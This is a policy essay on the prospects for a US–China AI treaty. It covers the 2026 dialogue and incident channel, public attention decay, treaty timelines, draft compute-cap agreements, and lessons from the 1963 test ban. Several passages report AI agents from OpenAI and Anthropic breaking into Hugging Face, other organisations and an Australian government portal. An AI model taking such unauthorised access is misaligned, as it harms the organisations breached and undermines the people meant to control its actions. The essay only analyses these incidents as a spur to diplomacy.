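An AI treaty would need the votes of eleven Republican senators. That is a modest number compared with 1963, when 25 of the party's 33 senators voted for the test ban, but a large one compared with 2024, when all 49 opposed the pandemic agreement. An AI treaty would resemble the test ban in limiting a dangerous technology, and the pandemic agreement in involving trust in China soon after COVID-19. Thune, Cruz and Hawley have all backed some kind of AI rules, but none of those rules involves Beijing. Even if all three supported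 a treaty, it would need eight more Republicans.

Congress could instead approve an executive agreement by passing a law, which in practice would need 60 votes in the Senate. If all 56 Democrats voted for it, four Republicans would have to join them. The Democratic majority in the House could pass it there. The president would have to negotiate the agreement and sign the law. If Trump vetoed a domestic AI bill, Congress would need two thirds of both houses to override him. In a full Senate that is 67 votes, the same number a treaty needs.

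## What the 2026 incidents changed in talks with Beijing

Before senators can vote on a treaty, Washington and Beijing have to agree on a text. In 2026 they set up a regular AI dialogue, agreed to create an incident channel and reached an unwritten understanding about military AI. None of these steps limits the AI that either country may build. The two governments had already agreed to the dialogue when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

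### One meeting in Geneva and one sentence about nuclear weapons

At their November 2023 summit, Biden and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Carnegie Endowment (2023) called this "a modest deliverable" and noted that the Chinese account was vaguer than the American one. The White House promised talks on the risks of advanced AI, while Beijing listed AI next to subjects such as counter-narcotics.

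The talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 and never resumed. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a newsletter article by someone who takes part in unofficial US–China exchanges, the Americans focused on the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese focused on American restrictions on their AI industry. Some Americans privately complained that Beijing had sent diplomats and general policy officials who did not engage with the risks of the most advanced models. A few months later, the United States hosted a meeting of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China.

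The two governments also wanted different things from the talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, treated AI as a security problem that needed specialists. Beijing saw the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as earlier climate talks had been.

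When Biden and Xi issued their November 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that nobody knew whether it would lead to further talks. It led to none during Trump's first year back in office, when his administration argued with Beijing mostly about chips. Trump and Xi met in South Korea in 2025 but did not revive the dialogue.

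### Mythos and the Beijing summit

AI safety returned to the agenda in the spring of 2026, shortly before Trump visited Beijing. Anthropic had built a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was very good at finding security flaws in software and could reportedly combine them into working attacks. The company gave access only to its own researchers and a few trusted outsiders, because most of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. On 24 April an American Treasury official said AI would be on the summit's agenda. In early May The Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering regular talks about models that behave unexpectedly, autonomous weapons, and attacks by terrorists or criminals using open-source tools.

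Geopolitechs suggests that Mythos shocked Washington into talking, and compares it to the Cuban missile crisis and Chernobyl. Chinese developers seemed likely to build something similar soon. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, estimated that they were six to twelve months behind Mythos, and an American government testing centre reportedly estimated that DeepSeek V4, a leading Chinese model, was about eight months behind the best American ones. Someone who distrusts Beijing can accept two arguments for talking to it. Chinese companies would catch up faster if only the United States reviewed such models before release, and terrorists could get the same capabilities from China if only the United States kept them from outsiders.

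Mythos had hurt nobody and probably alarmed officials more than voters. In that respect it was closer to the 1983 war scare than to the missile crisis. The evidence that it caused the talks is circumstantial, and the article is based, in its own words, on "fragments of information". But the timing fits, since Trump and Xi had the same trade disputes to settle when they met in 2025 and did not take up AI safety then.

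After the mid-May summit, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Standard reported that this confirmed what Bessent had already said. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) presents the visit mainly as a win for American workers, farmers and industry.

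In June the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, published a commentary on AI's role in relations with Washington. According to the South China Morning Post, it said that the world did not want an "AI Iron Curtain" and that competition and cooperation should coexist.

### The September texts, word by word

By the time Xi came to Washington in September, OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had broken into several organisations. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, cited the growing number of incidents and found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks. Xiao is deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

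Bessent focused on creating a communication channel when he met Chinese officials the weekend before the summit, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the meeting as the first AI dialogue between the two countries. It was the first under Trump, which probably explains why both governments later wrote about the "next" exchange.

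On 24 September Xi urged Trump to keep AI under human control, and Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The White House published its account of the visit late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published one in English a day later. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both accounts.

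| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "SI", for "super intelligence" | "AI" |
| Name of the forum | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the forum | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its "establishment" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits" | The same |
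| Incident channel | Both agreed to establish one | The same |

The most obvious difference is in the name. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", but the Chinese government then used "AI" throughout the passage. Although minor, the disagreement shows that one government's account of what both agreed to can be unreliable. That matters more for the November understanding on military AI, which is known mainly from American accounts.

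The other differences are smaller. The White House described the dialogue as already existing, while the Chinese wording could mean that the two sides still had to set it up. The White House also wrote "by November", which left room for an earlier meeting. Beijing, which was due to host the next summit in Shenzhen that month, wrote "in November". These differences may only reflect a translator's choices.

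Neither passage defines an incident or specifies what one government must tell the other and how soon. In the Hugging Face break-in, American agents attacked an American company, so under the American proposal officials could reasonably have decided that it did not concern Beijing. But ChinaTechNews also reports that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal in June. If the portal had been Chinese, Beijing would have had to guess whether Washington had ordered the attack, and a quick call could have helped.

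The AI passage was a small part of a long document. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) lists other results of the visit, including better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction, Chinese purchases of at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028, and a shared position that Iran must never have a nuclear weapon.

### An understanding that nobody wrote down

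Bessent described a slightly larger plan in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two governments to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. That would add some technical work to the dialogue, which the Geneva meeting had lacked. He also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

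Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The incident channel was still unfinished, and Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that day that the two sides were expected to settle its details in the coming days. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which draws on the official Xinhua account, reported that Xi called for better coordination against AI safety risks so that AI "always remains under human control". The article mentions no agreement about military AI.

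That news came from Bessent, who told CNBC a day later that the leaders had agreed on a role for humans in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him putting the agreement in three different ways:

- humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes
- AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions"
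- nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved

The first version would cover a drone choosing its own target. The last version might cover only the decision to start an operation, so a general could approve an attack and leave every later choice to machines. The Pentagon could probably accept that. Frudd reports that its head, Pete Hegseth, announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

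Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. It would also be hard to monitor, since outsiders cannot easily tell whether a person or a program chose a target. The leaders could have put it in writing, but the joint statement that Trump, Xi and Russian president Vladimir Putin issued on the same trip covered nuclear risks and several other subjects and left out the understanding on military AI.

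Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that AI mistakes would repeatedly kill people "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He would prefer governments to work out in advance how such errors could start or prolong a war.

On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would create "some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report by National Public Radio, treats this as a new position for Trump, who had insisted that regulation would help China. He did not say what the guardrails would be or when negotiators would write them.

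The two presidents planned to meet again at the Group of 20 (G20) summit in Miami in December. In July, Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* that Washington was cutting back the summit's agenda. The fourth meeting was still days away when The Korea Times published *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) on 3 December.

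Talks between the two militaries may have a better chance of producing a written rule. In November their officials met in Washington to discuss crisis communications and in Shanghai to discuss unsafe encounters between ships and aircraft. They are also working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, which Beijing disclosed after the September visit. The Korea Times attributes the memorandum's slow progress to disagreements within the American administration.

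| Step | Place on the scale of outcomes | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | A dialogue that met once | Nothing |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Joint statement | The use of AI in nuclear decisions |
| Beijing summit, May 2026 | Agreement to hold a dialogue | Nothing |
| State visit, September 2026 | Standing dialogue and alert line | Nothing |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Weaker than a joint statement, because it is unwritten | Some military uses of AI, by Bessent's account |
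| Trump's "joint guardrails", November 2026 | An announcement | Nothing yet |

Neither the 2024 statement nor the Shenzhen understanding would stop a company or an army from building a more capable model. After a year of break-ins and four months of alarm, the two governments' agreements were still in the bottom half of the scale.

### How much the incidents caused

Trump and Xi would have met in September even without the July break-ins. At the state dinner in Beijing on 14 May, Trump invited Xi to the White House for 24 September, according to *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) from CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS was already expecting four meetings that year, and the leaders had also agreed on an AI dialogue by then. The incidents therefore cannot explain the summits or the decision to start the dialogue, though they may have made it harder for either side to let it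 lapse as it had after Geneva.

The incident channel is the change most likely to have been caused by the incidents. Neither government mentioned a channel when it announced the dialogue in May, but American officials were pressing for one by September. The idea was older. Geopolitechs reported in May that American experts wanted early-warning systems and ways to share information about AI incidents across borders, and one of the subjects in The Wall Street Journal's report was models that behave unexpectedly. The newsletter AI Safety in China quotes a Chinese expert who, commenting on the May agreement, called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and preferred narrow steps, including a way to communicate about AI incidents. As Kingdon would have expected, officials took up a proposal that experts had already prepared. Like the 1963 hotline, it was the smallest one available.

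Officials have not given the break-ins as their reason for the talks. Bessent said in November that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Xi told Trump in September that they should guard together against the "misuse or malicious use" of AI, which sounds more like terrorists and hackers than runaway agents. Guo's reason in May was that the two leading AI powers ought to work together. But this is weak evidence that the break-ins did not matter, because Trump had called fears of AI taking over a hoax, and his officials could hardly say that those fears had led them to negotiate.

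Trade is a competing explanation for the AI dialogue. Bessent, the Treasury secretary, is the lead American official on relations with China, and he set up the dialogue with Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Security officials had led the American side in 2024. CSIS thinks Beijing wanted the May summit to extend the trade truce and hold off new tariffs and export controls. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* adds that Xi wants calm relations with Washington before a Communist Party congress in 2027. An AI dialogue lets both sides show that the relationship is working without giving up much.

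Events in November support this reading. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting and in the middle of the Nvidia scandal, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to rented chips. Beijing protested and threatened countermeasures, but the meeting went ahead and Xi still talked about cooperation on AI. On 24 November China extended a pause in its own limits on exporting gallium and other minerals used in chips. These events don't settle the question, because talks driven mainly by fear of AI might also have survived a trade dispute. But they do show that both governments had strong reasons unrelated to AI for keeping summits friendly.

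Leaders' meetings were also producing results on AI before the July break-ins, in November 2023, November 2024 and May 2026. The September and November results could continue that pattern, but trade and summit habits do not explain why the 2025 meeting in South Korea produced nothing on AI, or why Bessent made an incident channel his priority in September. The most likely explanation is that trade brought the leaders together, Mythos and the shrinking American lead put AI safety back on the agenda, and the break-ins led the two sides to add an incident channel to a general dialogue. Without the break-ins, there would probably still have been a dialogue in September, but perhaps no channel until later.

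### What both governments refuse

Neither government has accepted the idea of slowing down. Trump called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" meant to give China an advantage, according to ChinaTechNews. After the September summit, he said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" and was leading China "by a lot" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

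Chinese officials rejected the warnings for the opposite reason. ChinaTechNews reports that the Chinese leadership and state-backed media called Amodei's case for pacing AI development "fearmongering" designed to give the United States the advantage. Their suspicion had some basis, because Amodei also argued that other countries should prevent China from becoming the dominant AI power. There is less evidence of a formal refusal from China than from Trump. Beijing attacked the motives of Americans who wanted to slow down, but neither government appears to have publicly offered the other a joint slowdown.

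Each side described a slowdown as a trick that would help the other. A joint pause with inspections would address that worry in principle, but a government that suspects the proposal is a trick is unlikely to trust the inspectors.

The two governments also disagree about who should make the rules. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and that Washington rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Stan reports that the United States had also asked the G20 not to govern AI. At APEC Trump repeated that he opposed "globalist regulation", and a day later he announced guardrails with Xi. These positions are consistent if he objects to international bodies but not to a deal between two leaders. He told Fox News that both men wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

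Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese analysts worry a two-country arrangement would undercut China's campaign for AI governance through the United Nations and its claim to speak for developing countries. China has still agreed to every bilateral step since May, so this concern has not blocked small agreements. It could matter more if the two countries wrote a treaty and asked others to follow its rules.

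Inspection worries Chinese experts too. Checking a model thoroughly could require access to its training data, its code and its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Some of these experts think joint testing would let American intelligence collect secrets from Chinese companies. Khrushchev objected to test-ban inspectors for much the same reason. The same experts also recognise that promises are hard to verify without such access.

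Many Chinese observers also doubt that an American promise would last, because Congress or a later president could abandon a deal that the current administration sincerely wanted. Some analysts fear that China would accept real constraints and a future administration would then use the arrangement as evidence that China was secretive or had broken the rules. Others think Washington seeks guardrails when its technological lead is small and turns to pressure when the lead is large. An American president who boasts of a large lead gives them little reason to change that view.

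Wu Xinbo, a professor of international relations at Fudan University in Shanghai, was more optimistic after the Shenzhen meeting. He told Global Times that the Republican defeat in the midterms had not changed Trump's basic approach to China. But Trump leaves office in January 2029, and his successor may take a different approach.

These doubts would matter more for a cap than for an alert line. China would lose very little if Washington stopped answering the line, but if China slowed its developers for two years and a new US president then cancelled the deal, it could not get those years back.

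## Whether an agreement can be reached before attention fades

Four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, American and Chinese officials were still settling the details of the incident channel, the smallest agreement open to them. A treaty would take longer, and by the time one was ready, most of the people frightened by an incident might have stopped thinking about it. Senators would then feel less pressure to vote for the treaty.

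### How fast attention fades

Researchers can measure attention day by day from what people look up or post online. Igarashi, Okada and colleagues (2022), in *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point*, counted daily views of English Wikipedia articles about earthquakes, air accidents, mass murders, terrorist attacks and the deaths of well-known people. They followed each article for 300 days and fitted this formula:

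S(t) = C₁e<sup>−βt</sup> + C₂t<sup>−α</sup>

S(t) is the number of views t days after the peak, as a share of the peak. The first term represents people with a passing interest, whose views fall by a third every day when β is about 0.4, the typical value. The second term represents people with a lasting interest, whose views fall more and more slowly. In all five categories, the second group's views overtook the first group's 10 or 11 days after the peak, when the first group's views were down to about 1 percent of their starting level. With α at about 0.3, the second group's views then fall by roughly another 60 percent by day 300.

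Other studies give similar figures. *Hurricanes and hashtags* (2020) found that the median half-life of attention to a hurricane's hashtag was 5.3 days. At a steady rate, that would leave about 2 percent of the initial attention after a month, although attention to the larger storms did not fade steadily. *Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention* (2016) found that the first, fast drop in attention to air crashes ended after 3 to 10 days, regardless of the death toll. A deadlier AI accident might therefore attract more attention without holding it much longer.

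These studies probably exaggerate how fast political pressure disappears, because someone who stops reading about a plane crash may still want safer planes. Polls suggest a slower decline. Within a year of the missile crisis, hardly anyone still told Gallup that Cuba was the country's main problem. *Terrorism fades as Americans' top concern* (GZERO Media, 2026) reports that terrorism was the top concern of 46 percent of Americans the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and of less than 1 percent in August 2026, but two readings 25 years apart can't show when the decline happened.

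New events kept reviving attention to AI in 2026, so it did not fade the way it does after a single event. The September calls for a slowdown probably reached many people who had missed the July break-in. The Los Angeles Times reported that in late September about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

But few Americans put AI first. In a Gallup (2026) poll that ended on 19 July, before most people could have heard of the break-in, less than half of one percent named computers and technology as the country's most important problem. The economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities on 29 October, according to Saad's (2026) *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) described another pre-election survey in which the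 economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI. Many people worried about AI, but candidates still had more to gain from talking about prices.

Congress lost momentum faster than the public did. In September, the Senate's main AI talks went from an expected bill to a standstill in 19 days. In late November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, demanded a ban on superintelligence, in roughly the researchers' sense, and said it "can't wait until 2027", VOA reported. The ban will probably have to wait, because bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January and their sponsors must reintroduce them. A treaty that a president has sent to the Senate does not lapse, so its supporters would not have to start again.

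### How long agreements have taken

| Agreement | Starting point | Finished | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl conventions, adopted | Accident, 26 April 1986 | 26 September 1986 | 153 days |
| US–Soviet hotline, agreed | End of the missile crisis, 28 October 1962 | 20 June 1963 | 235 days |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed | The same | 5 August 1963 | 281 days |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, Senate vote | The same | 24 September 1963 | 331 days |
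| Montreal Protocol, adopted | Report of the ozone hole, May 1985 | September 1987 | About 28 months |
| Pandemic agreement, adopted | Decision to negotiate, December 2021 | May 2025 | About 41 months |

Suppose a frightening AI incident happened on 1 January 2027. If governments then moved as fast as they did on the Chernobyl conventions, they would have a text ready on 3 June. At the pace of the test ban, the Senate would vote on 28 November. At the pace of the Montreal Protocol, governments would adopt the text in May 2029, after Trump has left office. At the pace of the pandemic agreement, they would finish in mid-2030, even if they decided to negotiate on the day of the incident.

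The test ban treaty was signed 281 days after the Cuban missile crisis ended, but negotiators had been meeting in Geneva since October 1958, so it took almost five years from the start of the talks. An AI treaty negotiated from scratch after a crisis would not have that head start.

All of these agreements came long after the first burst of attention would have ended, but that attention was still useful. Reagan and the other leaders in Tokyo called for a convention nine days after Chernobyl, and once they had done so publicly, their officials could finish the work without much news coverage. The experts spent only 25 of the 153 days drafting. Most of the rest was spent calling the meeting, waiting for it to start, and waiting for the agency's members to adopt the result.

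Kennedy's treaty also passed after the public had turned to other things, but it was popular and the Republican leader in the Senate supported it. The Chernobyl conventions had hardly any opponents. An AI treaty would have well-funded opponents, who would benefit from every month of delay. If its supporters want to use public alarm, they will need to get senators to commit in the first few weeks, while the public would still notice a refusal.

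### What makes negotiation faster, and how much of it exists for AI

A finished draft saves the most time. In July 1963 the negotiators in Moscow needed only ten days because the American and British draft of August 1962 already had the same scope. Drafts for AI exist too, although no government has adopted one. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a short draft moratorium on dangerous AI development that borrows principles from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons.

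The fullest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out its articles in full, with a precedent for almost every one. By superintelligence they mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, a stricter definition than most. They wrote the text in advance because, in their view, leaders who finally decide to act must find prepared measures waiting for them. Its main provisions are:

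- No one may train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, and runs above 10<sup>22</sup> need approval and monitoring.
- Owners must keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip, in monitored facilities. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Governments must stop research that would lead toward superintelligence or make cheating easier.
- The United States and China are the first members of a council that governs the agreement and can amend it only by consensus.

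Reusing language from earlier treaties can save time. The draft's withdrawal clause, about "extraordinary events" that endanger a country's supreme interests, closely follows the one that Harriman and Gromyko argued over in 1963. But a country that withdrew from this agreement would first have to give up its large chip clusters, and other countries could still sabotage or bomb its AI facilities afterwards if they had credible evidence that it was building superintelligence. Lawyers could start work from this text the morning after a crisis, but it is hard to imagine 67 senators, or the Chinese leadership, accepting it within the same month.

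Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and risk leaking sensitive information through inspections. Senators and Chinese experts already raise these objections. The draft therefore shortens the technical part of a negotiation much more than the political part, which took longer in 1963.

Draft AI treaties also go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the calculations needed to reach a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. They put the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, at about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, four times the limit in their draft. If the trend held, a developer could have matched that model within the limit by the spring of 2026. Negotiators who used the draft after a crisis would have to argue about the limit again. The draft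 partly allows for this by letting a technical body change the limit later, subject to the council's veto.

An institution that can bring both sides together also saves time. When Chernobyl exploded, the IAEA was 29 years old and had lawyers, nuclear experts and members from both blocs. AI has no similar institution that both Washington and Beijing would be likely to use, and Trump's dislike of "globalist" regulation makes a new one unlikely soon. Such an institution matters less for a deal between two countries than it did for a convention among dozens. Bessent and He Lifeng already have a dialogue, and the two presidents' frequent summits give it deadlines. But the dialogue has no permanent technical staff, and the same officials also have to handle trade. The trade truce has a deadline in January, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip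 row*.

Verification is the least prepared part of an agreement. Scher and colleagues argue that inspectors could check a limit on AI training because training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Satellites can spot a site with more than 10,000 H100s by its size, electrical substations and heat. The chips alone would draw about 7 megawatts. Finding smaller clusters would need sales records, inspections and informants. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

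Even then, someone would have to find out what the chips were doing. Engineers have not yet built tamper-proof devices that could report this from inside a chip, so inspectors would at first need constant physical access to the machines. Governments could pay for trials of these methods before any crisis. Test-ban negotiators argued for five years over the number of inspections and never agreed, which suggests that governments should not wait for a crisis to start.

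### Thirteen days or several years

Some people who work on AI policy expect that a president who suddenly takes superintelligence seriously will call in a few advisers and the heads of the AI companies and make decisions in days, rather than start a long negotiation with hundreds of experts. Kennedy worked this way with about fifteen advisers during the Cuban missile crisis, between 16 and 28 October 1962. They therefore think treaty timetables are the wrong guide. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and almost two more to enter into force.

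That president would have to rely on checks governments already have, such as spies, satellites, inspectors and export records. He would accept a rough interim deal to gain time, and much more money and talent would then go into better methods. Supporters of this argument estimate that fewer than a hundred people now work full time on verifying limits on advanced AI. They want those people to concentrate on methods a government could use at once, and to leave elaborate devices until a deal brings funding for them.

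The evidence on attention favours this view, since a deal made in two weeks would not need news coverage to last longer than that. The view also fits what happened in 1986, when the leaders committed themselves within nine days.

But the thirteen days of 1962 did not produce a treaty. Over one weekend, Khrushchev agreed to take his missiles out of Cuba, and Kennedy promised not to invade the island and, secretly, to remove American missiles from Turkey. The terms were simple, and American planes could check that the missiles were removed from Cuba. Even so, the two leaders' letters left it unclear whether "offensive weapons" included Soviet bombers, and it took three more weeks of argument, until 20 November, to settle that they did. Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, refused to let inspectors in.

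Drafters in a hurry tend to leave out the hard definitions, as they did for reportable accidents after Chernobyl and for AI incidents in the September texts. The lack of a definition for AI incidents may be one reason officials were still working on the details of the incident channel two months later.

For AI, the main obstacle to a thirteen-day deal is that satellites can't show what a data centre is computing. Each government could confirm within days that the other's largest sites existed and were running, and perhaps that one had shut down, but not whether a running site was training a new model or answering customers' questions. A hurried agreement could require companies to switch off whole sites, which would also cut off their customers, or it could freeze training and rely mostly on trust until inspectors arrived.

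A short time limit would make trust less risky. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If that is still roughly right and China cheated on a three-month freeze, American companies would keep about half of their lead. Three months is also long enough to send the first inspectors and find out whether each side would admit them. The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 began as a one-year offer without inspectors and lasted almost three years.

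A president could probably get a temporary freeze quickly if both leaders were frightened, and could announce it without the Senate's approval. Turning it into a treaty would take months or years. The freeze would give negotiators that time, but American companies would have a reason to lobby against it for as long as it lasted.

### What a narrow first agreement could contain

The two governments could also sign something useful before a crisis or in its first weeks. Much of the preparation has already been done. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024), Ruhl, who manages a fund for work on global catastrophic risks, proposed an AI hotline 27 months before Trump and Xi agreed to the incident channel. He also proposed an agreement modelled on a 1971 US–Soviet one that covered nuclear accidents and advance notice of missile launches. The AI version would add notice of major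 training runs and of new military systems that use AI.

Scher and colleagues describe similar first steps in a staged path toward their full agreement, which they call one possible scenario, not a recommendation. Combining the proposals with what officials have already said gives a short list.

| Provision | What already exists | What could slow it down |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts, with a definition of an incident and a deadline for reporting it | The incident channel and the 1971 model | No federal law makes American companies report every serious incident |
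| Notice of large training runs | Proposals by Ruhl and by Scher and colleagues | The two sides would have to agree on a threshold |
| A written rule on human control of military decisions | The 2024 nuclear statement and the Shenzhen understanding | Bessent has described the understanding in three different ways |
| A promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections | A proposal by Scher and colleagues | It would be hard to prove who had launched an attack |
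| Exchange of methods for testing models | Bessent's plan of November 2026 | Chinese experts fear that testing would expose company secrets |
| Joint trials of inspection methods | Early research only | The same fear, on both sides |

A president could agree to all of this without a two-thirds Senate vote, and to most of it as a political promise. None of it would stop either country from building a more capable model. Joint inspection trials would probably do the most to speed up a later treaty, because they would start work on the part that takes longest.

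The first provision would help the most in a crisis, provided both sides used it. The two countries already have a hotline from 1998 and a military telephone link from 2008, but Ruhl points out that Chinese officials have a history of ignoring such calls, including during the dispute over a Chinese spy balloon in 2023. The military link did help in 2020, when American officials learned that Chinese commanders feared an attack and used it to reassure them that none was coming. Requiring each side to acknowledge an alert within a few hours, and to take part in a monthly test call, would show early whether calls were being answered.

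The United States would have to change its own rules before it could promise to notify China of training runs, because it would need a dependable way to learn about those runs itself. When Ruhl made his proposal, a Biden executive order required companies to tell the government about their largest runs, but Trump revoked it in January 2025.

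## Whether the change lasts once an agreement is made

Biden's reporting rule for large training runs lasted less than 15 months, while the 1963 test ban is still in force after 63 years. An agreement made after a crisis can last even if public concern and the wish to go further fade, as happened after 1963. The decision to keep allowing underground tests was a major reason for both outcomes.

### The test ban held and the public moved on

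After signing the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union never again tested a nuclear weapon in the open air. France and China refused to sign and kept testing above ground until 1974 and 1980, respectively. The treaty achieved its main purpose, reducing fallout. It remained in force after the Soviet Union dissolved, and by 2003 it had 124 members, according to Kimball and Boese.

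Public concern faded much sooner. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) reports that 64 percent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem in 1959. By 1965 only 16 percent did, and the subject soon disappeared from the list of urgent problems. Campaign groups shrank too. The Student Peace Union, which had drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions, disbanded after only 25 came in the spring of 1964.

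The test ban treaty was probably only one cause of the change in mood. Expectations of a world war had already dropped by April 1963, before anyone knew there would be a treaty. Eugene Rabinowitch, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, had noticed the change by January 1964 and attributed it to the test ban, the end of the Cuban conflict, and signs of better relations with Moscow.

Boyer thinks the treaties of these years made people feel safer by giving an appearance of progress. He concedes that the feeling had some basis, because war had become less likely, and fear depends on that as well as on the number of weapons. The tests were also out of public view. With no new fallout scares, novelists and film-makers lost interest in nuclear war, and television had nothing to show. Officials promoted nuclear power as the start of a better age. In 1967 the chairman of the Atomic Energy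 Commission gave a speech called "Need We Fear Our Nuclear Future?" and did not mention weapons. Nuclear strategy had also become so technical that few outsiders could argue about it.

Activists had their own reasons to stop. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* describes some of them as exhausted after a decade of campaigning, and the Vietnam War gave others a more urgent cause.

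People could be frightened again, but perhaps not for long. In 1970 two sociologists at the University of Missouri showed their students a documentary about the victims of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the students became more opposed to nuclear war. Boyer wonders whether they were like drivers who slow down after passing an accident and speed up again a few miles later.

As the fear faded, so did the wish to go further. Kimball and Boese argue that the treaty reduced the pressure for a full ban by removing the most visible and offensive part of the arms race. Underground testing became routine. Boyer reports that the United States carried out more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five before, some of them fifty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The earlier total was held down by the moratorium of 1958 to 1961, which covered nearly three of those five years. Still, the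 treaty clearly did not slow American weapons development. Bernard Feld, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later called it an "ecological blessing" but "an arms-control disaster".

Feld's judgment is too harsh if the alternative was no treaty. The two sides could not agree on inspectors in 1963, and continued fallout might not have changed that. Governments also later signed other agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the 1972 limits on missile defences. But these mostly did not restrict the weapons the two countries most wanted to build. The 1972 agreements, for example, did not stop either side from putting several warheads on one missile.

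### The full ban came 33 years later

The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1974 that capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but the Senate did not approve it until 1990. The movement for a full ban revived as the Cold War ended. The United States held its last test in 1992, and in 1996 it joined Russia, Britain, France and China in signing the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty.

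By then, monitoring stations could detect any test above one kiloton with "high probability", according to Burr and Montford. This removed much of the old dispute about inspections, but much of the fear had also faded. Senate Republicans opposed the treaty, and President Clinton asked the Senate to put it aside when he saw that he lacked the votes. Republican leaders held the vote anyway in October 1999. The treaty needed about two thirds of the vote to pass, but 48 senators voted for it and 51 against.

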